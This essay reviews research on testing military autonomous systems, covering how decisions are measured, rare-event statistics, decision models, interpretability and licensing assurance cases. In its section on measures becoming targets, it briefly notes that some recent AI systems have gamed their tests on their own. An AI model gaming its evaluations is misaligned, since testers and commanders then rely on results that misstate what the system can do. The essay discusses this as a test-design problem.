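Developers can train a system on the same measures. Porter and colleagues credit the team behind AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with finding a way to value positions in the middle of a game. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play it as often as its developers like, so they can check whether a highly valued position tends to lead to a win. Nobody can clear enough minefields to check an interim measure this way. A robot could quickly open 40 meters of lane toward a ditch that no vehicle can cross, and it would score very well until it reached the ditch.

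Porter and colleagues knew of no concerted effort in the Pentagon to create such measures. They recommended that the Pentagon first develop a common process for creating them, because they expected programs working alone to produce measures that were poor or that nobody else could reuse. They wanted military experts, computer scientists, psychologists, statisticians and engineers to take part, and lawyers and philosophers to help with measures of outcomes such as harm to civilians.

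The other remedy is expert review, which is how the military certifies human tacticians. When a student makes a questionable decision, the instructors ask for the reasons, because these are a better guide than the result of one exercise to how the student will do in other situations. To review a machine the same way, experts need either an explanation from the system or a decision model, which is an account of the information that causes it to decide as it does. Porter and colleagues prefer the explanation and call the model "a mitigation at best". That preference is debatable, because a machine, like a student, might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision, and reviewers couldn't detect this without some independent record of how it decided. They would also need to know which goals the machine passed over, since these can matter as much as the one it chose.

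### Judging perception

To judge whether a machine perceived a situation correctly, testers need to know what the situation was. If a system reports a tank in some trees at 1309, they can't mark the report right or wrong unless they know where every tank on the range was at that time. Porter and colleagues say testers often don't record such facts well enough, particularly in operational tests that last for days, and want programs to spend more on recording them. For some judgments, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable, people don't agree on a true answer. Whoever labels the test data then settles a moral question, and Porter and colleagues urge extreme caution in doing so.

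Testers usually score perception as a series of yes-or-no questions, where the only possible errors are a miss (not reporting an object that is present) and a false alarm (reporting one that is absent). But a report can be correct and still too vague, as when a system labels a Persian cat "mammal". Errors also differ in importance, and on most missions mistaking an ally for an enemy is worse than getting the ally's sex wrong. Statisticians have methods for overlapping and graded categories, but few testers know them, and Porter and colleagues call for more research and training.

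One of their footnotes shows how even a simple yes-or-no measure can mislead. A system drives ahead of the troops and declares whether a route is free of mines. Testers try it on 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones. It warns of mines on 99 of the mined routes, so its *sensitivity* is 99%, and it correctly passes 95 of the clear ones, so its *specificity* is 95%. It was right on 194 of 200 routes, so a naive analyst would report 97% accuracy.

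In the real world, though, mined routes are much rarer than one in two. If one route in ten is mined, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a warning is correct:

P(mined | warning) = (0.99 × 0.1) ÷ (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 69%

If one route in a hundred is mined, the probability that a warning is correct is 17%. Porter and colleagues describe the system's "accuracy" as dropping to 69% and 17%, but statisticians call this probability the positive predictive value. The 97% figure is the share of all routes the system judges correctly, and that share hardly changes. The table shows what the same system would do on 10,000 routes.

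| | Half of routes mined | One in ten | One in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 4,950 | 990 | 99 |
| False warnings | 250 | 450 | 495 |
| Mined routes missed | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Share of all routes judged correctly | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 95% | 69% | 17% |

In the last column, most warnings are false, but the absence of a warning is very reliable, since only one of the 9,406 routes that the system passes is mined. A commander needs to know both facts. Whether the system is useful depends on what the troops do with a warning. They may be glad to have it if they can check a route in five minutes, but they may start to ignore it if every warning means a long detour.

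The 17% figure is uncertain. Five false alarms in 100 clear routes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate between 1.6% and 11.3%. If sensitivity is 99% and one route in a hundred is mined, the share of warnings that are correct could be between 8% and 38%. To raise that share to 90%, the developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.11%. To show with 95% confidence that they had done so, testers would need about 2,700 clear routes without a false alarm.

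Testers can still use the balanced test, which measures both error rates efficiently, and apply the real proportion of mined routes afterward. Mining only one route in a hundred would waste most of their runs. Porter and colleagues suggest calculating the result for a range of proportions if the real one is unknown. Testers have to assume that the error rates from the test range also hold in the field.

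Rare events also cause trouble in training. Sparrow and colleagues explain that developers often train a system on roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and penalize false alarms more heavily to compensate. If developers have few real examples of mines, they reuse them, and the system may learn the peculiarities of those examples. Testing it on data held back from training is then less helpful than usual, because the held-back sets are much alike.

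Developers may also have to accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. Suppose they make the route-checking system less sensitive, so that it detects 90% of mined routes and raises false alarms on 0.5% of clear ones. If one route in a hundred is mined, about 65% of its warnings would be correct, up from 17%. But out of 10,000 routes, it would miss ten mined ones instead of one.

Sparrow and colleagues use radar to show that testers should identify the kind of problem they have before asking for a repair. A Doppler radar, which detects movement, should easily detect fast vehicles, so if it misses them, something is broken. Wind in the trees can produce signals similar to those from slow vehicles, so designers have to trade missed targets against false alarms. A stationary vehicle may be indistinguishable from its background, in which case no change to that radar will help. For many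 autonomous systems, nobody has a theory that predicts which problems are easy.

### Finding the decision that went wrong

Procedural decisions are the easiest to measure. If the machine had a sensible goal and a correct picture of the situation, testers can judge its actions by whether it reached the goal, using familiar measures such as the probability of a hit. It is harder to establish that the goal was sensible and the picture correct. For example, a robot may steer flawlessly around a puddle that it has mistaken for a crater, and delay its platoon by ten minutes because of that error in perception.

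The 2018 paper by Sparrow and colleagues is more useful here because it concentrates on diagnosis. They argue that mission results and "black box" tests, in which testers see only a system's inputs and outputs, aren't enough to establish that a complex system's decisions are dependable. One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian crossing a road at night. Early reports suggested that the car had detected her but had not tried to avoid her. Sparrow and colleagues, writing before the investigation had finished, listed several possible reasons, each of which would require a different repair. The software might have classified her as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, misjudged where she was on the road, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have detected the danger but left the response to the human driver, because its designers expected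 too many false alarms.

The 2018 paper divides a machine's decisions into perception, reasoning and selection, which doesn't quite match the later roadmap. Predicting that the pedestrian would move out of the way is reasoning in the 2018 paper, but in the roadmap it would presumably be part of representing the situation. Selection covers choosing a course of action, which the roadmap splits into choosing a goal and choosing the next step. The extra category for reasoning helps engineers look for a fault, but the roadmap's division is probably better for planning a test, since goals and actions need such different measures.

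To tell the faults apart, testers have to compare the machine's *world model*, the internal database it uses to make decisions, with what was really there. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish a world model that is wrong from one that is incomplete. A car that judges its grip on the road only from its wheels may have correct information and still brake badly on ice, because its world model doesn't include temperature. A test of perceptual accuracy would not detect this gap, because every entry in the database would be right. If the world model is correct and complete enough, and the machine still acts against the priorities of its mission, the fault is in selection.

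Testers can make these comparisons only if the machine records what input it received, how it interpreted that input and what it chose. Both papers recommend building in such recording, which IDA's researchers call cognitive instrumentation. Human observers can't replace it, because two scenes that look the same to a person may be quite different inputs to the software.

Recording has limits too. Small machines have little room or power for it. It also works best when the software has separate stages with intelligible outputs, and Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that some AI doesn't divide cleanly into perception, reasoning and selection. If a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands, testers can record thousands of internal numbers without finding one that represents a mine. They can still judge whether the robot did well, but may not be able to tell which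 decision caused a failure. Sparrow and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers could measure the quality of decisions in a given scenario but had no theory for assessing it in general.

### Keeping the measures from becoming the target

Once a measure goes into a contract, developers have a reason to improve that number whether or not the system gets better at its job. Porter and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Machine learning makes the problem worse because it is good at optimizing whatever its developers specify. If the contract counts only detected mines, for example, a robot that gives a warning at every pebble will score well despite its false alarms.

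Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses recommend several measures for each part of a mission. To attack a target, for example, a system has to detect, identify, track, locate, engage and destroy it, and testers could measure each of these steps in more than one way. A robot that warns at every pebble would then fail on false alarms. But each added measure is another chance for a good system to fail through bad luck. If a contract has ten independent measures and a good enough system has a 5% chance of failing each one, the chance that it fails at least one is about 40%. Testers should therefore decide before the test how to combine the results, or they will reject good systems for chance failures.

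Porter and colleagues would also tell developers the tasks, the missions and the broad criteria for success, but not the exact formulas for the measures. In competitions between suppliers, testers could pick a random subset of the measures at each of several sites and keep developers from collecting training data there. This would make it harder to build a robot that does well only on one test range.

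Hidden measures also create problems for an honest developer. Its engineers can't train the system on them or check their progress before the test. A company bidding for the contract would probably charge more to cover the risk of failing on a measure it had never seen, and if it did fail, its lawyers would ask how it could have violated a requirement it was never shown. Under the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), testers work with requirement writers to make sure that each requirement is testable in principle and that a workable test program can support the evaluation. A secret formula may satisfy the tester on both points and still leave the contractor not knowing what to design for. Porter and colleagues say that requirements must be acceptable to contractors, but they don't work out how to achieve this.

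Two parts of their advice also conflict. They want measures of intermediate progress partly so that developers can train systems on them, which is impossible if the measures are secret. The Pentagon could publish some measures for training and keep others secret for the test, but the secret ones would not stay secret forever. Developers learn something about what the testers measure from each score they receive, so they can anticipate a measure much better after five rounds of testing than when it is new. Some recent AI systems have gamed their tests without any help from a developer, a problem discussed in a later section.

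As a further safeguard, Porter and colleagues want requirements to include a judgment of how well the system performs the whole mission. Instructors already make such judgments about soldiers in training, but equipment contracts have rarely required them. A panel of experts is harder to game than a formula, but a contractor can more easily dispute the panel's verdict.

### Testing an AI that combines data

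The examples so far involve machines that move, but many military AI systems only give people information. IDA's web page *Enhancing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* lists test concepts and measures for AI among the institute's capabilities, along with benchmarks tailored to generative AI. In *Operational T&E of AI-Supported Data Integration, Fusion, and Analysis Systems*, Miller, Ausman and colleagues (2024) present a notional operational test for software that merges data from different sources. In the abstract, they propose using both new and existing test methods, and they ask how accurate the AI's output is, which is a question about technical performance.

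Testers could reasonably measure more than one thing. In this invented example, software combines drone video, radar and radio intercepts into a map of enemy vehicles. Testers put 40 vehicles on the range, each with a device that records its position. The map shows 50 symbols. Of these, 36 correspond to different real vehicles, eight are duplicates and six correspond to nothing. Nine of the 36 are labeled as the wrong type of vehicle.

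The software has found 90% of the vehicles, but it has correctly labeled only 68% of all the vehicles, and only 72% of its symbols represent a separate real vehicle. An officer who counts the symbols will overestimate the number of enemy vehicles by a quarter. That error matters if the officer is deciding how many missiles to send, but it may not matter if the officer only needs to know which of two bridges the enemy is approaching.

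An accuracy score therefore has to be connected to the decisions people make with the map. In the abstract of their IDA briefing *AI + Autonomy T&E in DoD*, Vickers and colleagues (2023) say tests of AI often emphasize the algorithm's accuracy over the whole system's performance. They think this may be adequate for some uses but not for many complex ones. They also warn that traditional operational tests can miss new sources of risk.

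For the invented map, testers could replay the same recorded data to several staff teams. Each team would work through one scenario with the software and a different one with its existing tools, and the testers would vary which scenario and which tools came first. They would record how long each team took to choose a bridge to defend and whether it chose the right one. They would also vary conditions likely to confuse the software, such as decoys, jamming and contradictory sources. They would save the software's intermediate results to trace a bad choice to a duplicate symbol or a wrong label. With eight teams, they would have only eight independent comparisons, even if the software had drawn thousands of symbols.

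## When can results be extended to situations that were not tested?

Even a long test covers only a few of the situations a system will encounter. Testers who have measured the mine-clearing robot's decisions in wet clay and dry sand still have to tell a commander what it will do in gravel. Porter and colleagues say testers can either test every situation or test some and generalize to the rest. The Department of Defense (2018) had already said that testing every possible state and input of an autonomous system was unachievable, so testers have to generalize. The roadmap's central argument is about what they need to know before they can.

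Aircraft testers can generalize because they know from aerodynamics which factors drive an aircraft's performance. They predict the limits of safe flight, fly near them, and infer that the aircraft is safe inside those limits and unsafe beyond them. The theory also carries over from one aircraft to the next, but Porter and colleagues write that the "physics of decision making" can be totally different between two systems. People predict one another fairly well using common sense, a rough model of how humans decide, but a machine may decide differently.

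Testers therefore need a decision model for each system. They already have one for a pressure mine. Weight sets it off, so anyone can infer without a trial that it will explode under a friendly soldier as well as an enemy. A sentry robot that shoots enemies who come too close does a similar job, but until testers know how it identifies an enemy and estimates distance, they have little basis for predicting what it will do outside their trials.

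### Two cues that always appear together

Porter and colleagues give a hypothetical example. In many places the ground rises at the edge of the road, because of a curb, a sidewalk or a bank. A self-driving car trained and tested there may learn to detect the rise instead of the edge. It stays on the road in every trial, but when it later comes to a cliff, it detects no rise and drives off.

An invented test shows why the trials did not reveal this. The testers steer the car toward various features and record whether it turns away. The last four columns show what the car would do under each of four rules.

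| Run | Road ends? | Ground rises? | Rule: road ends | Rule: ground rises | Rule: both | Rule: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curb | Yes | Yes | Turns | Turns | Turns | Turns |
| Grass bank | Yes | Yes | Turns | Turns | Turns | Turns |
| Open lane, dry | No | No | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on |
| Open lane, wet | No | No | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on |
| *Added:* flat gravel shoulder | Yes | No | Turns | Goes on | Goes on | Turns |
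| *Added:* speed bump | No | Yes | Goes on | Turns | Goes on | Turns |

All four rules fit the first four runs, and repeating those runs a hundred times would give the testers no reason to prefer one rule over the others. In a regression, the columns for the two cues would be identical, so the determinant of X′X would be zero and no analysis could separate the cues' effects.

The two added runs settle the matter. On the gravel shoulder, two of the rules make the car turn and two make it go on. The speed bump then separates the rules within each pair. In the terms of information theory, four equally likely rules amount to two bits of uncertainty. Another curb removes none of it, while each added run removes one bit. (If the car behaved erratically, the testers would need several runs of each kind.)

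But the testers could add these runs only because they had thought of the rise. Suppose a change in color also coincided with the edge in every trial. Then 64 yes-or-no rules would fit the first four runs, and the testers would have to run all six missing combinations of the three cues to tell the rules apart. With ten such cues, there would be 1,022 missing combinations. Nobody can list every regularity in a large set of training data, let alone test them all, so testers need another way to find out which cues the system uses.

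In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this kind of ambiguity on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. One possible rule required equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and another required proper nesting. Every training string either satisfied both rules or broke both. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

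The researchers then tried 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as a closing parenthesis followed by an opening one. Some networks accepted them because they had learned to count, and others rejected them because they had learned to check the nesting. A few classified the strings by the first symbol alone, a shortcut they had not used on familiar strings. All the networks would have passed an acceptance test on familiar strings. Which rule a network learned depended partly on its number of layers and partly on chance.

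### Obtaining a decision model

Porter and colleagues propose that testers obtain a decision model, quickly check whether it describes a sensible way to decide, and then verify, validate and accredit it. How testers obtain the model depends on the system's design.

A *symbolic* system works with content that a person can read, such as a rule that marks any buried metal object as a possible mine. In a neural network, the same step may consist of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Designs also range from *monolithic*, where one large process turns all the inputs into outputs, to *modular*, where each part passes its results to the next, and many systems fall in between.

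| Design | How testers could obtain a model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | Study the rules and trace what passes between the parts | A large set of rules can be hard to predict and may not cover every situation |
| Neural modules with readable outputs | Trace the flow, then test single modules and longer chains | An early error spreads through the chain |
| One large neural network | Vary the inputs and map their effects on the outputs | This takes a great deal of realistic data |

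For a single large network, testers have to work from data. They might make a salience map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. The images should come from the system's own type of sensor, because networks can be sensitive to small differences between sensors.

Recorded images are adequate for testing software that only classifies what it receives. They are much less useful for a drone that can fly around an ambiguous object to get a better view, because the recording doesn't contain the view from the other side. Such a drone needs live trials or a simulation. But to validate the simulation, testers have to know which features of the world it must reproduce, and they wanted to learn that from the decision model. Porter and colleagues call this a catch-22. One workaround is to scan a whole test range with lasers and simulate everything on it, but the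 simulation may run slower than real time, and it covers only that range's terrain.

Testers can examine a modular system in more detail, even if each module is a neural network. In one of the roadmap's examples, a module finds edges in an image, later modules assemble them into shapes, and the last one recognizes the object. Testers can feed artificial edges to the second module and check what it produces. They then join the modules into longer and longer chains, starting from both ends.

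Porter and colleagues advise against assuming that a system will work well because each of its modules does. If five modules run in a chain, each is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chain is right only about 90% of the time. The actual rate could be lower, because one module's mistake may result in an input to the next that is unlike anything it was trained on.

### Checking the model and looking for surprises

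A decision model can predict a system's behavior perfectly even if the system's strategy for making decisions is bad. Porter and colleagues would look for bad strategies early, because it takes much less evidence to show that a strategy will fail than to show that it will work. If the model shows that a car uses painted lines to find the edge of the road, an expert can predict trouble on dirt roads without testing it there, and a car meant for dirt roads should go back to its designers.

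Reviewers can also ask whether the developers trained the system on a task as complex as the real one. Networks trained on flat, still images often fail to recognize an object from a new angle. Or reviewers can compare the system's strategy with one that already works in many environments, which for now mostly means human and animal perception. This comparison can mislead, because two strategies that behave alike on every road with a curb may behave differently near a cliff.

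If the model passes this review, testers *verify* it by comparing its predictions with what the actual software does. They then *validate* it under realistic conditions. They would usually begin in simulation, use the results to get permission for limited live trials, and use those trials to check both the decision model and the simulation. When a prediction fails, they revise the model and try again. *Accrediting* the model means officially accepting it for a stated purpose. A tester who wants to estimate performance between two trials needs a more exact model than a soldier who only has to decide whether to switch the robot on. Accreditation may lapse when the system changes through retraining or through the memory that some AI agents build up.

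The most useful trials for this purpose are those in which rival models make different predictions, as they do at the gravel shoulder. Porter and colleagues point to experimental design methods that other fields use to discriminate between models. They also recommend sequential designs, but acknowledge that the Pentagon would have to solve some methodological problems before using them for AI.

Many testers worry about *discontinuities*, points at which a system's behavior changes sharply in conditions nobody has tested. According to the roadmap, Sparrow and colleagues raised this concern, as did *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018). Porter and colleagues found that people in the Pentagon tend to look for places where performance goes from good to bad. Porter's group would rather look for places where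 the testers' predictions go from right to wrong. In their view, the testers had the wrong model of the car at the cliff. The car responds to rises in the ground there as it did everywhere else, so its behavior has no discontinuity.

On this view, testers should also worry about an unexpected success. Suppose they predict that the robot will miss most plastic mines in wet clay, and it finds all 20. Something they don't understand, perhaps the disturbed soil, is causing the detections, so they should doubt their predictions for other mines too. A predictable failure can be easier to manage. If the commander knows that the robot misses plastic mines in clay, soldiers can go over the clay with hand-held detectors.

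Porter and colleagues say that good performance they couldn't predict reduces their confidence in generalizing as much as bad performance does. That is right as a statement about the decision model, but a test director with five days left on the range still has good reason to investigate failures first, because a failure might kill someone.

### Rights to the software and data

Testers can do little to extend results to untested situations if the developer won't let them examine how the system works. Porter and colleagues report that programs they encountered had refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions. To protect their algorithms, the same programs had also refused to let testers install recording equipment. The testers therefore could not see how the systems worked, although the designers understood them.

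The IDA researchers conclude that the Pentagon may have to own the rights to the decision software and to the data it produces. They acknowledge that developers have strong reasons to resist and that the department has failed to get such rights before. A contract that gave testers supervised access without ownership would be easier to negotiate and might be enough for a single test. But the Pentagon would have to negotiate again whenever it wanted to examine a new version, reuse a module or hire someone else to repair the software. For a neural network, testers would want the training data as well as the code and parameters, because they could then discover, for example, that every road edge in the data had a curb.

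### Can interpretability research supply the model?

In 2020, Porter and colleagues wrote that attempts to understand a network's intermediate layers were extremely labor-intensive and had mixed success. Researchers have since done a great deal of work in *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to identify the computations inside a trained network. They often look for a *circuit*, a small set of components that seems to produce a particular behavior. They test a proposed circuit by *ablation*, which means switching components off or replacing their values to see what changes. If researchers could show that the car's circuit for avoiding road edges responded only to height, they would have found the fault before anyone drove the car to a cliff.

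One obstacle is that a network may have several circuits that explain the same behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examined networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. The networks' task was to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Many different circuits reproduced the behavior perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

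*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the explanation depends on the analyst's choices. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale ran the same software with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and converted each resulting circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI law. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two statements picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behavior mainly to the network's early layers, and the next most common to its late layers.

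Agreeing on a single measure of success would reduce the disagreement only from 73% to 59%. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but even among circuits of equal size, statements about location alone disagreed 27% of the time. The figure for random circuits was 38%, so the method does better than chance. The study covers one small model and one task. One of the four measures of success supplied about half of the usable results, so the 73% depends partly on how many results came from each measure.

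Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they also found circuits with different components, but these were functionally interchangeable. Mahale checked whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not. Results may vary with the model, the task and the method, and even from one answer to the next. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. This is a problem for testers because the uncertain decisions are the ones they would most like to explain.

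These results weaken IDA's proposal less than they might seem to, because Porter and colleagues require the decision model only to predict behavior, not to be the only true account of the system. If two circuits led to the same predictions for every input, testers could use either one. But if the circuits agreed on every tested input and differed on the rest, testers would face the same problem as with the curb and the grass bank.

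Li and colleagues tested whether they could predict how a network would treat unfamiliar strings from its *attention*, the weights that determine how much it draws on each symbol, while it processed familiar ones. Networks whose attention tracked the places where the nesting went wrong usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings as well. Ablation showed that some of the components involved worked against the rule they predicted, so the attention pattern was a sign of the rule and not its cause. A tester could still use a reliable sign, but Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules beforehand and had 270 networks in which to look for a correlation. A weapons program is more likely to have one mine detector and no list of the rules it might have learned.

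Scale is also a problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a substantial gap between explaining one behavior of GPT-2 small and explaining reasoning or planning in the most advanced systems. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists related open problems, including how to evaluate such explanations and whether they transfer between networks. None of this work is close to producing a decision model of a large network that testers could accredit.

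Testers can still use an explanation of a model's behavior to decide what to test. If a circuit or a salience map suggests that a mine detector responds to disturbed soil, they can dig and refill empty holes, and leave some real mines buried for a year so that the soil above them settles. The trials will show whether the suggestion is wrong, so the explanation doesn't need to be accredited first.

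### What testers can claim without a model

Testers can estimate a system's average failure rate across the mix of situations in which it will be used by drawing trials at random from that mix. They don't need to know how the system makes decisions. If 299 independent trials produce no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. Porter and colleagues leave out this option when they say that without a decision model, the Pentagon can only test exhaustively or blindly accept an unknown risk.

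The claim holds only for that mix of situations. Suppose one road edge in a thousand is a cliff in the region where the testers work, and the car fails only at cliffs. There is a 74% chance that 299 randomly chosen edges include no cliff, so the car would probably pass, and its failure rate in that region would be only 0.1%. In mountains where one edge in ten is a cliff, it would fail one time in ten. The testers' statement about their own region would still be true, but applying it in the mountains would be dangerous.

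A commander could keep the car out of the mountains, or a program could add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the software driving the car. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes runtime assurance among its test methods. Porter and colleagues describe software of this general kind, which takes control from the less-tested system when it enters forbidden conditions. Someone has to choose those conditions, and a monitor that checked only the car's speed would not stop it from driving off the cliff at a legal speed.

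IDA's researchers would probably reply that the Pentagon shouldn't buy a system it can't explain when it could ask for a different design. The roadmap recommends common, modular architectures partly for this reason. A modular car might have one network that maps the height of the ground, another that identifies pavement, and a readable rule that keeps the car on pavement and away from drops. Testers could give the rule a simulated cliff and check its response. The pavement network might still rely on curbs to identify pavement, but testers would have a narrower question, and they could check its labels against thousands of surveyed images without driving anywhere.

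Dividing a system into modules is likely to reduce its performance somewhat. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that fully symbolic systems typically do worse than neural networks on specific tasks, and that monolithic systems can be easier for developers to optimize, but they don't quantify the loss. A module can use only what the previous one passes on. If the robot's sensor module outputs "metal object, 20 centimeters deep", the next module can't use a faint detail in the signal that might have distinguished a mine from a tin can.

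Suppose a robot that uses a single network finds 97% of the mines on the test range and a modular robot finds 93%. On similar ground, the modular robot would leave four more mines in every hundred for the soldiers behind it. On untested ground, nobody knows which robot is better, but the testers have more basis for predicting where the modular one will fail. A commander who clears the same desert every day might reasonably choose the single network, while one who could be sent anywhere has more reason to choose the modular robot despite the extra misses.

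## What evidence would justify permission to use an autonomous system?

An official has to decide whether soldiers may use the mine-clearing robot, and under what conditions. The official will have results from test lanes, simulations and software reviews, but no single result will be enough to decide. David Tate, David Sparrow and their colleagues at IDA have studied how to combine such results into an *assurance case*, which consists of a claim that the system is fit for a stated use, the evidence for the claim, and the argument that connects them.

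*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposed that the military license autonomous machines much as states license drivers. The Air Force Research Laboratory funded the paper, which builds on a Department of Defense strategy that listed assurance arguments among its goals. Tate condensed the proposal into two pages in May 2019, and that October he gave a briefing on what testers need from the assurance case. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, IDA produced version 2.0 of the framework in 2021.

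### Working backward from the claim

Tate's October briefing, *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019), starts with the convincing argument that officials need in order to authorize a system. That argument determines what evidence testers must collect, which determines what they must measure and therefore which instruments the machine must carry. "A pile of evidence is not an argument," Tate writes, and testers who collect data before working out the argument may find that nobody recorded a quantity it needs.

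He lists the usual sources of evidence: exhaustive testing, mathematical proofs about software, designed experiments, monitors that watch the system while it runs, and trained human operators. Autonomy weakens most of them. The machine can be in too many states to test them all, and testers don't know every factor that matters. Monitors interact with the software they watch, so they must be tested too. Close teamwork between people and machines adds more states and factors.

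Officials also need evidence that an autonomous system will *not* do certain things. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, compare a rifle with an autonomous weapon. The people who certify a rifle as safe check that it won't explode in the soldier's face, but they don't check that nobody will fire it at friendly troops, because the army deals with that risk by screening and training soldiers. The designers of an autonomous weapon have to deal with that risk in the machine, and testers then have to show that the weapon won't fire at friendly troops. A marksman can prove that he can hit a six-inch target at 400 meters by hitting one, but no number of trials can prove that a machine will never shoot a civilian, so officials have to settle for reasonable confidence.

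### A small case for a driverless truck

The two-page version of *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) uses the goal of not crashing into trees as an example. A vehicle that hits a tree may have failed to see it, recognize it, understand that trees are impassable, or plan a path around it. It may also have chosen to hit the tree to avoid something worse.

In an invented example, an army wants a driverless supply truck for forest tracks. The developers claim that the truck will stop before hitting a tree in its path when driving by day at up to 20 km/h. They work backward from the claim, dividing it into parts and choosing a measurement and an instrument for each.

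| Part of the claim | Measurement | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor picks up the tree at 15 meters or more | Distance at the first signal | Survey of the trees; recording of raw sensor data |
| The software decides to brake within 1.5 seconds | Time from the first signal to the order to brake | Time-stamped record of labels, plans and orders |
| The brakes slow the truck by 4 m/s² | Stopping distance | Position recorder |

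At 20 km/h, the truck covers 8.3 meters in 1.5 seconds, which leaves 6.7 of the original 15 meters. Braking then takes v²/2a, or 3.9 meters, so the truck stops with almost three meters to spare.

The case fails if rain turns the ground to mud. The brakes might then slow the truck by only 2 m/s², so it would need 7.7 meters to brake but have only 6.7. The claim included no condition about mud, and the brake engineers had tested on dry ground. The developers could limit the claim to dry ground, or limit the truck to 15 km/h in mud, where it would need 10.6 of the 15 meters available to stop.

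The number of trials is another weak point. Suppose the truck stops for all 299 trees in its trials, which puts its collision rate below 1% per tree with 95% confidence. If a typical trip includes 50 such trees, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one collision per trip could still be as high as 39%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 15,000 trees without a collision. The testers can also use the distances in the table. If the truck always stops with two or three meters to spare, they have more reason for confidence than if they know only that it hit no trees.

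The gap would be worse if part of the argument were missing. If every tree in the trials was standing, the software may have learned to look for upright trunks, just as the hypothetical self-driving car relied on rises in the ground. The truck might then drive into a trunk lying across the track. Tate therefore wants evidence that the machine behaves correctly for the right reasons, since those reasons carry over to untested situations. His example is PilotNet, a network that Nvidia trained to steer a car. An analysis of the pixels that influenced its steering showed that it almost entirely ignored the road surface and relied on features that indicate where the road isn't.

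The claim itself may also be wrong. If a soldier steps onto the track and the truck can't stop in time, it should probably swerve into a tree. The developers would have to add that exception to the claim and find evidence for it, including evidence that the truck won't mistake a deer for a soldier.

### What a license would cover

Under the 2016 proposal, a license would specify a particular system's permitted missions and environments, and the concept of operations it must follow, meaning the plan for how people will use it. The truck's license might cover carrying supplies on dry forest tracks by day, with a soldier in the next vehicle who can stop it by radio. Without that soldier, the license would no longer apply. Tate and colleagues write that the licensed "system" would in many cases be a team of people and machines.

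IDA researchers expect developers to earn wider licenses in steps. In one example, a drone plans its own reconnaissance flights, and wind is the main difficulty. Wind pushes the drone off its path and makes it misjudge its speed, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. The drone might first get a license for light winds over flat ground. Later licenses would allow either stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and the last would cover general operations. The drone could do useful work under the early licenses, and those flights would give testers data for the later ones.

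*Technical Areas*, the companion volume to Tate, Grier and colleagues' *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), compares this with Maryland's rules for teenage drivers. For the first 151 days, new drivers can't carry passengers under 18 from outside their immediate family without a qualified supervisor. They also face limits on driving after midnight, and an accident restarts their 18-month provisional period. The comparison is imperfect, as the appendix partly acknowledges, because officials developed these rules by observing many teenage drivers over a long time, and nobody has comparable experience with driverless trucks. The first licensing authority would therefore have to guess which restrictions matter.

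The 2016 paper doesn't say which office would issue the licenses. It refers only to "the controlling authority", and the 2019 summary to "a certifying authority". The summary mentions military safety bodies, such as the Joint Services-Software Safety Authorities, that already act much like certifiers, though their work is poorly integrated with development and other testing. In the briefing, Tate allows for several authorities but says that separate cases for safety, security and reliability would be harder and less efficient than one combined case. He presents this as an assertion without proof. It is plausible, since a failure to recognize a tree can be a safety problem, a mission failure and an opening for an enemy at once. But a single authority might give in to pressure to field the truck, and there would be no other authority to refuse permission.

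A license would also differ from the approvals that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required in 2018, which gave permission to develop a weapon. Before formal development, three senior officials had to check that the weapon's design would let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment. Tate and Sparrow noted that the basis for this certification was not yet well defined.

The summary's most radical proposal is that the Pentagon eliminate the distinctions between developmental testing, operational testing and reassessment after fielding. Title 10 keeps developmental and operational testing under separate officials, for good reasons. The Pentagon could keep that separation and still give both officials the same records, which seems to be nearly all that the licensing argument requires.

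### Evidence that accumulates

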